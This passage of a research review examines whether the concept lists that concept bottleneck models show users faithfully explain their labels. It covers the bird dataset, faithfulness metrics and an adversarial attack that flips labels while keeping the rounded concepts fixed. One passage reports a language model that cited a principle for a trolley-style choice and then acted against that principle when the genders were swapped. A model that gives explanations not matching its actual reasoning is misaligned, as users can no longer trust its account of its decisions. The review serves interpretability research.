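# Are concept-based explanations faithful when similar concept predictions lead to very different outputs?

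## How a concept bottleneck model explains a prediction

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning classifier's output by listing features that a person can name, which researchers call concepts. If a classifier labels a photograph "Savannah sparrow", the explanation might read "striped chest, white throat". Such explanations are appealing because anyone with a bird guide can check a claim about stripes, while the numbers inside a neural network have no evident meaning.

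The best-known design with built-in concept-based explanations is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). It predicts concepts from the input, then predicts the label from those concepts. The list of concepts therefore looks like the reason for the label, but researchers have disputed whether it is, partly because two almost identical images can get the same list of concepts but different labels.

### From photograph to label

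*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its present form. Much earlier models had also predicted named attributes first and then the label, but networks that predicted the label directly from pixels had overtaken them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed a simple way to convert an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model. They resize one of its layers to have one neuron per concept, and add a term to the training objective that pushes each neuron towards the human annotation for its concept.

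A concept bottleneck model is a composition of two functions, f(g(x)). The concept encoder g turns an image x into a score for each concept, usually between 0 and 1. The label predictor f turns these scores into a label. The image can influence the label only through the scores, which is why they are called a "bottleneck".

A small model that Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built for a user study makes a convenient example. It separates two species, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow, by means of six concepts. Two of them, "striped chest" and "warm-colored chest", are enough to follow a photograph through both stages. Suppose (the numbers here are only an illustration) that the label predictor computes

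t = 4 × (striped chest) − 4 × (warm-colored chest) − 1

and converts t into a probability of "Savannah" with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−t). For photograph A the encoder gives "striped chest" a score of 0.90 and "warm-colored chest" a score of 0.20. Then t is 1.8, and the model outputs "Savannah" with a probability of 86%.

Users typically see less than this. Participants in the study by Bogani and colleagues saw each concept as a box, blue if the model had detected it and gray if not. Each box corresponds to a binary concept prediction, a yes or no obtained by rounding the score, usually at 0.5. For photograph A, the binary predictions are "striped chest: yes, warm-colored chest: no", and a user would naturally conclude that the bird is a Savannah sparrow because its chest has stripes and no warm color.

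The input to the label predictor is a separate design choice. In a soft bottleneck, the label predictor receives the continuous scores. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines a hard bottleneck as one whose label predictor accepts only the rounded values. Two photographs with different scores that round to the same values therefore get the same prediction in a hard bottleneck, but can get different predictions in a soft one.

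| Photograph | Striped chest | Warm-colored chest | List the user reads | Soft bottleneck | Hard bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | striped, not warm | Savannah, 86% | Savannah, 95% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.45 | striped, not warm | Le Conte's, 60% | Savannah, 95% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | not striped, not warm | Le Conte's, 65% | Le Conte's, 73% |

A and B have the same list, but the soft model gives them different labels. The hard model cannot do this because it feeds the same two values into the same formula. Hard bottlenecks have not replaced soft ones, mainly because of accuracy. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that the performance of hard bottlenecks is usually limited.

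### Three ways of training

Anyone who trains a CBM has to decide what the label predictor learns from. Koh and colleagues compared three answers.

In independent training the two parts never meet until the model is in use. The encoder learns to reproduce the human concept annotations from images, and the label predictor learns to get from those same annotations to the label. In sequential training the encoder comes first, and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's own scores, so it can adapt to the encoder's habitual mistakes. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimizing, over all training images,

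label error + λ × concept error,

where the weight λ sets how much the concepts count. With λ near zero the model turns into an ordinary network that ignores the concepts, and with a very large λ it approaches the sequential model. Only joint training lets the label error flow back into the encoder and reshape the concept scores themselves.

In Koh and colleagues' 2020 experiments on bird photographs, the independent and sequential models mislabeled about 24% of test images, the joint model 19.9%, and an ordinary network 17.5%. The joint model closed most of the gap with λ at only 0.01. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) gives the trade-off as a rule that joint training produces the best labels and independent training the best concepts. That rule fits Koh and colleagues' other task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays, but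 not the birds, where the joint model also had the lowest concept error (3.1%, against 3.4% for the other two).

In the sequential and joint bird models, the label predictor receives logits, unbounded numbers, rather than the scores between 0 and 1 that the logistic function would produce from them.

### Interventions

In an intervention, a person replaces a concept's predicted value with one they choose, and only the label predictor runs again. Suppose photograph C shows a Savannah sparrow whose stripes the encoder missed. A user who can see the stripes sets "striped chest" to 1. Then t becomes 2.2, and the output changes from Le Conte's to Savannah, with a probability of 90%.

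A model that works on logits has no obvious number for a user to enter for "yes", so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of a concept's logits over the training data when the concept was present and the 5th percentile when it was absent. They also replaced related concepts together, because a person looking at a wing reports its color rather than answering separate questions about red, black and brown. With these rules, interventions substantially reduced label errors on birds, though a large gain required replacing several groups of concepts. Interventions worked best on independently trained models, which makes sense because the label predictor in such a model has learned from true concept values, which the user supplies.

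Besides correcting errors, interventions are the most direct check on whether the label depends on the concepts at all. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats them as an operational test that distinguishes a model that uses its concepts from one that only outputs them alongside the label. A model can be accurate and still fail this test. On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues trained one joint model with a very small λ, and its error rose slightly when they gave it the true concepts.

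The check has a limit, because a user can change the label just by confirming what is on the screen. A user who looks at photograph B agrees with the list that the chest has stripes and is not warm-colored. If the user then enters 0 for "warm-colored chest", the score drops from 0.45 to 0, t rises to 1.4, and the label flips to Savannah.

### The bird dataset

Most of the evidence about CBMs comes from one image dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each with yes-or-no annotations for 312 attributes, such as "has red wing", in 28 groups like wing color and bill shape. A single crowdworker who was not a birding expert annotated each image. The annotations are noisy, partly because one worker may call a belly red where another would call it rufous.

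Koh and colleagues reduced the noise by majority vote. If more than half of the crow photographs were annotated with "black wings", they labeled every crow as having black wings. They then dropped attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112. Nearly all later work on CBMs with CUB uses this version.

After the vote, all photographs of a species share one list of 112 concepts, and each species has a different list, so the true concepts determine the species. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, confirmed this with a simple classifier that labeled every test bird correctly from the true concepts alone.

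Because concepts are labeled by species, a model that recognizes the species can also get all 112 concepts right without looking for any of them, including those the photograph does not show. A bird photographed from behind is still labeled "striped breast" if its species has one. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species-level labels match what annotators recorded for each image on about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on about 84% when only the most confident annotations count. When they trained classifiers on the per-image annotations instead of the species-level labels, the best one identified the species 37.5% of the time.

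By these figures, a detector that reported exactly what the annotator saw in each photograph would match about 82% of the species-level labels, while the 2020 CBMs, with their 3% concept error, match about 97%. Saralajew and colleagues infer that such models must be predicting the concepts typical of a species from cues to the species as a whole. Some of the 18% disagreement is surely annotator error, which the vote was meant to remove, so a detector that reported what is actually visible could score above 82%. But 15 points is a large gap to attribute to annotator error alone, and some of the disagreement comes from photographs in which the bird's legs or tail are out of view.

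### What "faithful" means

The usual definition of faithfulness comes from research on language. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. For a CBM, this means that the listed concepts produced the label. The definition is still current, but it remains difficult to apply. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

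Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model made it. This may be worse than no explanation. For the same reason, they reject user performance as evidence of faithfulness. In the sparrow study, people who worked unaided classified 73% of the birds correctly, and people who also saw the model's label and concepts classified 82% correctly. This result favors showing concepts, but it doesn't establish whether the concepts produced the model's labels.

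Faithfulness also differs from concept accuracy. In photograph C, the encoder missed the stripes, so the explanation describes the bird incorrectly. It is still faithful, because the low score for stripes did lead the model to output "Le Conte's". Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not use the correct answers, because one wants to understand a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Other papers use the word differently. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call concept scores faithful when they match the true concepts. Moreau and colleagues require both accurate detection and scores that carry no information beyond the concept's meaning (such extra information is called leakage). Two papers can therefore both report an "unfaithful" CBM but have found quite different faults. This report uses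 Jacovi and Goldberg's definition.

CBMs have an advantage in meeting this standard because their explanation is part of how they compute the prediction. A post-hoc explanation is made for a network that was trained without one. A common method fits a probe, a small classifier that predicts concepts from the network's internal activity. When Koh and colleagues did this with an ordinary bird classifier, the probes got 9.3% of concepts wrong, about three times the error of the CBMs. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the network, which may never use it. A CBM, by contrast, computes the label from its concept scores alone.

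That is a good argument about the scores, but it does not automatically apply to the rounded list that the user reads. Jacovi and Goldberg warn in general that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify. Their example is attention weights in language models, which researchers assumed were explanatory by construction until tests cast doubt on them.

### What counts as the same explanation

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If so, different decisions should come with different explanations. They are describing what researchers assume, and they note that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for establishing it. Photographs A and B, which share a list but get different labels, are the kind of case that would count against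 a CBM.

How strongly these cases count depends on what "the same concepts" means. Opsahl and Antun, whose altered images started this argument, round concept predictions at 0.5 before comparing them, and count outputs as different when the label changes. This treats 0.51 and 0.99 as the same but 0.49 and 0.51 as different. If the explanation is the rounded list, it leaves out whatever separated A and B. CUB supports a stronger conclusion because no two species share a list. If a model gives the same list for two images but predicts a different species for each, the list must not match the predicted species for at least one of them.

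If the explanation is the set of concept scores, A and B have different explanations. Their scores differ by 0.30 and 0.25, and the formula accounts for both labels exactly. A serious challenge to faithfulness would then need nearly equal scores, and whether scores are nearly equal depends on the scale. Scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 are close as probabilities, but their logits are 4.6 and 9.2, and many CBMs pass logits to the label predictor.

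"Different outputs" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a different label or a very different probability. With 200 species to choose from, the label can change because the top probability slips from 34% to 33% and a rival overtakes it, though little has changed inside the model. A probability can also climb from 51% to 99% without changing the label. The most troubling case is a large jump in probability between images with almost identical scores, which can occur only if the label predictor is steep enough. In the sparrow formula, a change of 0.01 in one score moves the probability by at most one percentage point when the weights are 4, but could move it from 12% to 88% when they are 400.

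## The case that the same concepts with different labels make the explanation unfaithful

A user should be able to predict a model's output from its explanation, but photographs A and B show that this can fail. A user who has seen the list "striped, not warm" given for "Savannah" on one photograph will expect "Savannah" when the same list appears for the other. The soft model outputs "Le Conte's" instead, so something other than the list must have made the difference. Anyone can check for such cases without examining the network's internals.

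### Guessing what the model will do

Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, lists three goals of CBMs: interpretability, the ability to intervene, and "predictability", the ability to predict the label from the concepts alone. Other researchers measure something similar to predictability by asking a person or a language model to guess a classifier's output. In *ConSim* (2025), the guesser first studies examples with the classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, then guesses the classifier's output on new examples and is scored on the share of correct guesses. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) describes a study of this kind with 125 participants. Most had to find concepts in an image and then use an explanation built from 8, 16 or 32 concepts to guess the model's prediction, while a comparison group worked from example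 images.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject naming the bird as a test of faithfulness, but they list a different task, guessing the model's decision, among the existing tests. An explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's.

The same idea has recently reached language models, which can explain their answers in words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked five other models to predict the answer for a similar patient, with and without the first model's explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

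(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The explanations delivered between 11% and 37% of it, but 5% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle run into four men and swerving into four women. It continued straight, citing the principle that one should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The principle applies equally to both scenarios, yet the model's choices differed, just as a concept-based model can assign different labels to the same list of concepts.

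### Similar reasoning, similar decisions

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the tests of faithfulness in the literature to three assumptions. The Model Assumption, which underlies the guessing tests, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The Linearity Assumption, which matters for heat maps over words or pixels, is that parts of the input contribute independently. The Prediction Assumption is the one already described, that on similar inputs, similar decisions go with similar reasoning. The argument about concept lists depends on this third assumption, from which they infer that similar decisions should have similar explanations and dissimilar decisions should have dissimilar ones.

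Researchers have attacked CBMs on both halves of that inference. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) describes small image changes that remove a detected concept, add an absent one, or do both at once, while the label stays the same. Such attacks make the explanation unreliable as a description of the image. They are weaker evidence that the concepts did not produce the label, because a label predictor can correctly assign several lists of concepts to one species, such as when a raven is missing one feature.

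An explanation is harder to defend as faithful when two examples get the same list of concepts but different labels. A function returns only one value for a given input, so if the label predictor worked only from the list, it would give both examples the same label.

### Consistency and sufficiency

One such pair of images is enough to show that the list does not fix the label, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turned the requirement into a number. Write F(x) for the label that the whole model gives image x, and e(x) for the explanation. The local consistency of the explanation at x is

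m(x) = Pr[ F(x′) = F(x) | e(x′) = e(x) ],

where x′ is a random image from among those the model will meet in practice. In words, it is the probability that another image with the same explanation gets the same label. Global consistency is the average of m(x) over all images.

Take ten images that share one explanation. The model labels seven of them "raven" and three "crow". For each of the ravens, a random draw from the ten gives the same label with a probability of 0.7, and for each of the crows with a probability of 0.3. The average is

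0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

A reader who knew only the explanation and guessed at random, choosing "raven" 70% of the time and "crow" 30%, would also be right this often. A reader who always guessed "raven" would be right 70% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this kind of random guessing has at most twice the error rate of always guessing the most common output (here 42% against 30%). Consistency therefore measures, within a factor of two in the error rate, how well anyone could predict the output from the explanation alone.

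If these ten images were part of a collection of 100 and the other 90 were fully consistent, global consistency would be 0.1 × 0.58 + 0.9 × 1, or about 0.96. The same model would score much lower in a forest full of crows and ravens. Dasgupta and colleagues stress that the faithfulness of an explanation depends on which inputs arise, and that users may have to reassess it in each setting.

Their other measure, sufficiency, also covers images that fit an explanation but were given a different one. Suppose a landscape classifier labels a picture "savannah" and explains this with "contains a zebra". Another picture also contains a zebra, but its explanation is "contains a baobab tree". Consistency leaves out the second picture because its explanation is different, whereas sufficiency requires that it be labeled "savannah" too.

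When a CBM displays its complete list of concepts and the encoder decides which concepts are present, sufficiency and consistency are equal, because every image fits exactly one list. They differ when a person decides. In the sparrow example, the encoder missed the stripes in photograph C. A person would say that C fits "striped, not warm", the list that accompanied "Savannah" for photograph A, but the model labeled C "Le Conte's". This pair counts against sufficiency but not against consistency.

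A high consistency score can be easy to get. A model that outputs "raven" for 90% of all images reaches 0.82 with an explanation that never changes. An explanation that is different for every image scores a perfect 1, because no two images share one. Dasgupta and colleagues show that one cannot verify faithfulness from examples unless many inputs share each explanation. This condition can be hard to meet for CBMs on the bird dataset CUB, which has 112 yes-or-no concepts and fewer than 12,000 photographs. The concepts allow 2^112 possible lists, about 5 × 10^33, so few photographs will share a complete list by chance unless the encoder is very accurate.

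Despite these drawbacks, other researchers have used consistency as a working definition of faithfulness. Wu, Keoliya and colleagues (2024), in *DISCRET*, built a system that estimates how much a treatment would help an individual. It writes a rule about the person's features, retrieves all records that satisfy the rule, and computes the estimate from those records alone, so two people with the same rule always get the same estimate. Wu and colleagues thus showed that a model can meet the consistency standard with accuracy comparable to the best opaque models.

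### An attack that changes the label and keeps the list

Opsahl and Antun (2024) took one photograph and constructed a second with the same predicted concepts but a different label. They ran this attack on ordinary CBMs, although most of their paper is about "hybrid" models, which use concepts to learn from less data and deliberately let other information pass around the bottleneck. The choice matters because that extra information can change a hybrid model's label while the concepts stay the same.

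Opsahl and Antun's method extends projected gradient descent, a standard way of finding adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a model fail. The standard version repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that most increases the label error. They added a step to keep the concept predictions from changing. Each round goes as follows.

1. The algorithm computes the direction in which each pixel should change to increase the label error.
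2. It looks for concepts that are about to flip. With the setting that worked best, these are concepts with a logit between −0.1 and 0.1, or a score between about 0.475 and 0.525.
3. For each of these concepts, it finds the pixels whose planned change would push the score towards the other side of 0.5, and multiplies those changes by a small negative number such as −0.1. This cancels them and adds a slight push the other way.
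4. It applies the changes and runs the model again.

The attack succeeds when the label changes and every rounded concept stays the same. It fails as soon as one concept flips, when the protection step has reversed the change to every pixel, or when the rounds run out. A failed run does not prove that an image is safe, because the algorithm cannot go back and try another route after a concept flips, and Opsahl and Antun say a better algorithm is surely possible. They say their aim was to show that such images exist and are easy to make.

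They ran the attack on CUB and on ConceptShapes, two datasets they had built because the bird labels are unreliable. Each ConceptShapes image shows two shapes in random positions, and the class is the combination, such as "triangle–triangle" or "hexagon–pentagon". Four kinds of shape give 10 classes, and six give 21. The concepts describe everything except the kind of shape. Five cover the shapes' size, outline thickness, outline color, fill color and stripes. Four optional ones cover the colors and stripes of the upper and lower background.

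The concepts help with classification only because the generator links them to the classes. For each class, it draws some concepts with probability s and the others with probability 1 − s. At s = 0.5, the concepts don't help tell classes apart, and at s = 1, the class determines them. Opsahl and Antun used s = 0.98 in their main experiments. With five concepts, all of them then take their typical values in about 90% of images (0.98^5), and with nine, in about 83%.

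For the birds, they attached a bottleneck to an image network that other researchers had trained on general photographs, and kept that network fixed. They trained the ConceptShapes models from scratch. In each case they attacked the best CBM from their search over training settings, using every test image that the model had classified correctly before the attack.

| Dataset | Concepts | Attack that protects the concepts | Ordinary attack |
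|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 200 species | 112 | 57.4% | 16.2% |
| ConceptShapes, 10 classes | 5 | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| ConceptShapes, 21 classes | 9 | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Both columns give the share of images for which the label changed but the rounded concepts did not. For more than half of the bird images, the model could be made to give two different labels with the same 112 rounded concept predictions.

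On ConceptShapes, the protection step added only about four percentage points to the ordinary attack's success rate. The ordinary attack aims only to change the label, yet it left all the rounded concepts unchanged in roughly a quarter to a third of cases. The protection step made a much larger difference on CUB, probably because the attack fails if any of the 112 concepts changes.

Opsahl and Antun conclude that the result casts doubt on the interpretability of concept-based models, because the same interpretation can accompany "vastly different model behavior".

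### How two concepts are enough

The mechanism does not require a deep network. Suppose a label predictor separates ravens from crows with two concept scores, a for "thick bill" and b for "wedge-shaped tail". It computes

t = 10a + 10b − 12

and outputs "raven" if t is above 0, otherwise "crow". An image with scores (0.90, 0.35) gives t = 9 + 3.5 − 12 = 0.5, so the label is "raven". An altered version with scores (0.80, 0.35) gives t = 8 + 3.5 − 12 = −0.5, so the label is "crow". Both pairs round to (1, 0), and the user sees "thick bill, no wedge-shaped tail" both times.

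The attacker can change the label by lowering a by slightly more than 0.05, while the list stays the same until a has fallen by 0.40. Any reduction between these two amounts therefore changes the label without changing the list.

A reader also learns very little about the model's output from the list (1, 0). The score a can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and b anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so t can range from −7 to 3. If the model converts t into a probability with the logistic function, the probability of "raven" can range from 0.1% to 95%.

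Other lists are more informative. If neither concept is present, t cannot rise above −2, and the label is always "crow". No attack of this kind can work on such an image, so the explanation passes the consistency test. Faithfulness in this sense can therefore vary between lists within one model. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading faithfulness this way, over regions of the input space, so that users know which explanations they can rely on.

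With more concepts, small changes in their scores can add up to a larger change in the output. Suppose a label predictor has 112 concepts, each with a weight of 10 or −10. If an attacker moves every score by 0.01 in the harmful direction, the weighted sum t changes by 11.2, which would overturn a confident prediction. Yet the rounded list of concepts changes only where a score was within 0.01 of the threshold.

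### Weaknesses of the experiment

The most obvious objection, which also applied to photographs A and B, is that the test compares only rounded concepts, while the exact scores differ and account for both labels. A hard bottleneck would therefore be immune to the attack. But many presentations of CBMs show users a list of detected concepts, and as the attack shows, this list does not always determine the label.

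The bird model had also learned its concepts badly. About half of the CUB test images had 15 or more wrong concepts out of 112, which Opsahl and Antun describe as roughly the level of random guessing, given that most concepts are absent from most birds. Koh and colleagues' 2020 CBMs got about 3% of concepts wrong, or three to four per image. Inaccurate concepts do not by themselves make an explanation unfaithful, but they make the 57.4% figure a poor guide to better models. When concepts are unreliable, patterns in the exact scores can improve a label predictor's accuracy more. Opsahl and Antun's results are consistent with this, because their CBM's accuracy on birds fell substantially when they rounded the scores.

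The algorithm's formal limit on how far each pixel may move hardly restricted the image changes, because Opsahl and Antun set it to 1 and pixel values start between 0 and 1. The number of rounds and the size of each step limited the changes instead. On CUB, 300 rounds of 0.000075 add up to at most 0.0225, or about six of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, which nobody would notice. On ConceptShapes, 800 rounds of 0.001 add up to at most 0.8, most of the way from black to white. Successful runs stop early and may have needed far less, and Opsahl and Antun describe the altered images as looking identical to the originals. But they don't report the average size of the changes, so for ConceptShapes readers have to trust that description.

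The changes on CUB were tiny, but the concepts were poor. On ConceptShapes, the model had learned the concepts properly, but the permitted changes were large. The paper has no experiment with both good concepts and a tight limit on the changes, which would be the most useful one to see.

The concepts in ConceptShapes also leave out the shapes that define the classes, so two images can have exactly the same colors, stripes and outlines but belong to different classes. A model that labeled both correctly would have to break consistency, which would hardly be a fault. CUB doesn't have this problem because each species has its own list of concepts.

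Opsahl and Antun's measurements also do not show that the outputs were "vastly different". The algorithm stops at the first change of label, so the altered image always ends up near a tie between two labels. They do not report how sure the model was of the original label, so the change in the output may have been large or slight.

### Whether a constructed counterexample should count

Some critics would set the whole experiment aside because deep networks of every kind are vulnerable to adversarial changes. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) attributes this vulnerability to the very large number of input dimensions, which lets small changes to the input cause major changes in the prediction. On this view, the attack shows a known weakness of deep networks and has little to do with explanations.

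The familiar weakness to adversarial changes explains why the label changes so easily, but not why the concepts stay the same. If an adversarial change to a crow photograph made the model detect a wedge-shaped tail and output "raven", the explanation would still be useful, since the user would see an unusual concept and could trace the error to it. In Opsahl and Antun's images, the user sees no unusual concept.

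Jacovi and Goldberg raise a more serious objection, that searching for counterexamples is unproductive. An explanation approximates a model's reasoning and must lose information, so some inputs will always expose a difference. Critics can therefore refute any method, which doesn't help anyone decide which methods are good enough to use. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather know how faithful a method is.

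The argument has more force against CBMs than against explanations of finished networks. Nobody expects a summary written after the fact to be exact. But CBMs were promoted as predicting the label from the concepts themselves, with no approximation, and a single counterexample can refute that claim. If defenders fall back on saying that the rounded list of concepts is a useful approximation, the right question is Jacovi and Goldberg's, which is how faithful the explanation is.

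We can't answer that question from the attack's success rate. A rate of 57.4% means that, for 57.4% of the images tested, the algorithm found at least one nearby image with the same list and a different label. Consistency depends on how common such images are among those the model is given in use. Adversarial images almost never occur by accident, so a model could be vulnerable to the attack on most photographs and still have a consistency close to 1 in ordinary use. Mayne and colleagues had a similar concern, so they took similar patients from real datasets, because artificial alterations can produce cases unlike any the model would be given.

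Which measure matters depends on the user's situation. A birdwatcher with a phone app can tolerate rare failures that nobody is trying to cause. An insurer who lets claimants submit their own photographs has to consider that some may try to cause them. An auditor may want to certify that a model's decisions depend only on the listed concepts, and the existence of the second image shows that they don't, however rarely such an image would turn up in practice.

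### Later evidence

The attack has had little follow-up. *Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl, 2026), a peer-reviewed version, repeats the conclusion, but no independent group appears to have replicated the experiment.

The closest later study, Sridhar's *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026), trained a CBM on 15 CUB species with all 312 attributes. Sridhar calculated the smallest shift in the concept scores that would change the label and found an average length of 0.46. Spread evenly over 312 scores, that would be about 0.026 each, which would leave most rounded lists nearly intact. But this isn't a replication, because the calculation does not hold the rounded concepts fixed and the smallest shift may not be spread evenly. The measurements should also be treated with caution, because Sridhar reports that a defensive training method raised the length to over 4,200, while two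 sets of 312 scores between 0 and 1 can be at most 17.7 apart.

Saralajew and colleagues came across more persuasive evidence, from less contrived images, while testing whether concept scores respond to the right part of a bird. They used a concept embedding model, a variant of the CBM that represents each concept by a vector of numbers as well as a score. For each concept present in a photograph, they blurred the body part it refers to and compared the label and the concept's score before and after. The label changed in 19.4% of the 25,994 comparisons, while the concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring a random patch lowered the score by about half as much.

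Nobody had optimized these blurs to deceive the model, and a bird's wing may well be out of focus in a real photograph. A user who watched the concept's score would usually have seen no reason for the new label. The parallel with Opsahl and Antun's attack is still loose. Saralajew and colleagues tracked the score of the concept for the blurred body part, and other concepts may have changed. More importantly, the label predictor in a concept embedding model receives the vectors, so information can reach the label without appearing in any score, whereas anything that changes the label in an ordinary CBM has to pass through the scores.

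## The case that the concept scores still explain the output

An ordinary CBM computes the label from the concept scores alone. The altered images that Opsahl and Antun made had different scores from the originals, so a defender of the design can deny that they had the same explanation. The defender can also argue that every classifier has to change its label somewhere, and that we can learn little about the images people actually take from ones built by an attacker. Some of these arguments are stronger than others.

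### The label is a function of the scores

A soft CBM's consistency, as Dasgupta and colleagues define it, depends on what e(x), the explanation of image x, stands for. If e(x) is the complete set of scores, consistency is 1 on any collection of images, because the label predictor always returns the same output for the same scores. Consistency can fall below 1 only if e(x) is the rounded list.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove a similar result for SHAP, which explains a prediction by giving each input feature a positive or negative number. The numbers add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same numbers must have the same output. When a CBM's label predictor is a weighted sum, a user can check the arithmetic in much the same way. In the raven example, the smaller contribution of "thick bill" (8 points instead of 9) correctly and completely explains why the label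 changed.

The guarantee does not cover hybrid models or concept embedding models, which can also use information outside the concept scores to predict the label. Saralajew and colleagues could not reconstruct the predictions of concept embedding models from the displayed scores, because the concept vectors held information that the scores lacked.

### What exact scores are worth to a user

People read a concept score as "hooked beak: yes" rather than as 0.8731. A program could display all 112 scores to four decimals, but then two photographs would almost never have the same explanation, so it would be trivial that the same explanation always comes with the same output.

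Dasgupta and colleagues prove that examples cannot verify faithfulness in this situation by constructing two explanation methods for the same model. The two give identical explanations on any finite sample, although one has a consistency of 1 and the other 0.5. The problem also appeared in their experiments, where one method explained a classifier of movie reviews by highlighting every word of each review. Its true consistency is 1, since the same words always get the same label, but the estimate from samples of 1,000 reviews was 0 because no explanation occurred twice. A method that highlighted only the word with the largest weight scored 0.69.

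Rounding makes consistency measurable again, and some kinds of rounding discard less detail than others. Dasgupta and colleagues tried several on the SHAP explanations of a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The estimated consistency was 0.02 with the exact numbers, 0.11 with two decimals and 0.95 with one. It was 0.68 when they kept only the sign of each number, which is the closest equivalent of a yes-or-no concept list. One decimal did worse than signs alone on a dataset of chess positions, where the estimates were 0 and 0.33. Still, the income result suggests that a CBM could display more detail than "yes" or "no" without showing four decimals, and that the yes-or-no list may be needlessly coarse.

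A defender can reply that no samples are needed, because the architecture of a CBM shows that the scores determine the label. Dasgupta and colleagues accept this kind of proof for methods whose workings are known. But the same proof shows that the pixels determine the label, as does the activity in any layer of an ordinary image classifier that all the information passes through. A printout of those numbers would be perfectly consistent and would explain nothing. Concept scores are better only because each one has a name, so the defense also depends on the names being right.

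Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, give an example of what happens when this condition fails. They studied prototype-based networks, which compare parts of an image with stored pieces of training images and compute the label from the similarities. In networks trained on the CUB bird images, they replaced the stored pieces of birds with the pieces of car photographs that the network represented most similarly. The most accurate of the altered networks still identified 85.7% of the birds, compared with 87.2% before the change. When one altered network classified a least auklet, a small seabird, the most important feature was the resemblance between the bird's eye and a car headlight.

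The label in these networks is a function of the similarity scores, just as the label in a CBM is a function of the concept scores. But similarity to a headlight is not an acceptable reason to label an image an auklet. Baniecki and Biecek expect CBMs to resist this manipulation, because training ties each score to human annotations and a user can compare a named concept with the image, but they did not test this. The protection is also weaker on CUB, where the annotations describe the species rather than the individual photograph.

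### Every classifier has a boundary

We can turn a digital photograph of a raven into a photograph of a crow in steps that each change one pixel by one brightness level. If the classifier labels the two photographs differently, its label must change at some step. The images just before and after that step differ in a single pixel by an amount that nobody could see. Such pairs of images exist for every classifier that uses more than one label, whether or not it has concepts.

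In a soft CBM, the rounded list will almost certainly be the same on both sides of the step, since it would change only if a concept score crossed 0.5 exactly where the label changes. Pairs of images with the same list but different labels therefore exist in practically every soft CBM, however good its concepts are, so their existence alone isn't much of a discovery. Opsahl and Antun's experiment also shows that such pairs lie close to many real test images, including more than half of the bird photographs it covered.

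The same reasoning applies to the scores themselves. If two sets of scores get different labels, the midpoint of the straight line between them must have a different label from at least one end. At least one half of the line therefore still has different labels at its ends, and that half can be split in the same way. After ten rounds, the two ends are about a thousandth of the original distance apart and still have different labels. Even a user reading the scores to three decimals would sometimes see the same numbers with different labels.

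A label change near a boundary is harmless if the model's confidence was low on both sides. In the raven example, the score for "thick bill" fell from 0.90 to 0.80 and the probability of "raven" fell from 0.62 to 0.38. A user who saw these probabilities would know that the model had low confidence both times.

Multiplying the weights and the constant by ten gives t = 100a + 100b − 120. Every pair of scores keeps its label because the sign of t doesn't change. But for the same two images, the probability of "raven" now falls from 99% to 1%. With the tail score still at 0.35, a bill score of 0.88 gives a 95% probability of "raven" and a bill score of 0.82 gives 5%. The scores still determine the output, but a difference of 0.06 in "thick bill" hardly seems like a reason for a person to switch from near certainty about one species to near certainty about the other.

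The boundary argument therefore defends only the first model, and Opsahl and Antun's count of changed labels is not enough to tell the two models apart. We would also need the probabilities before and after each attack, or a limit on how sharply the label predictor's output can change with the concept scores.

### Do labels change when the scores move?

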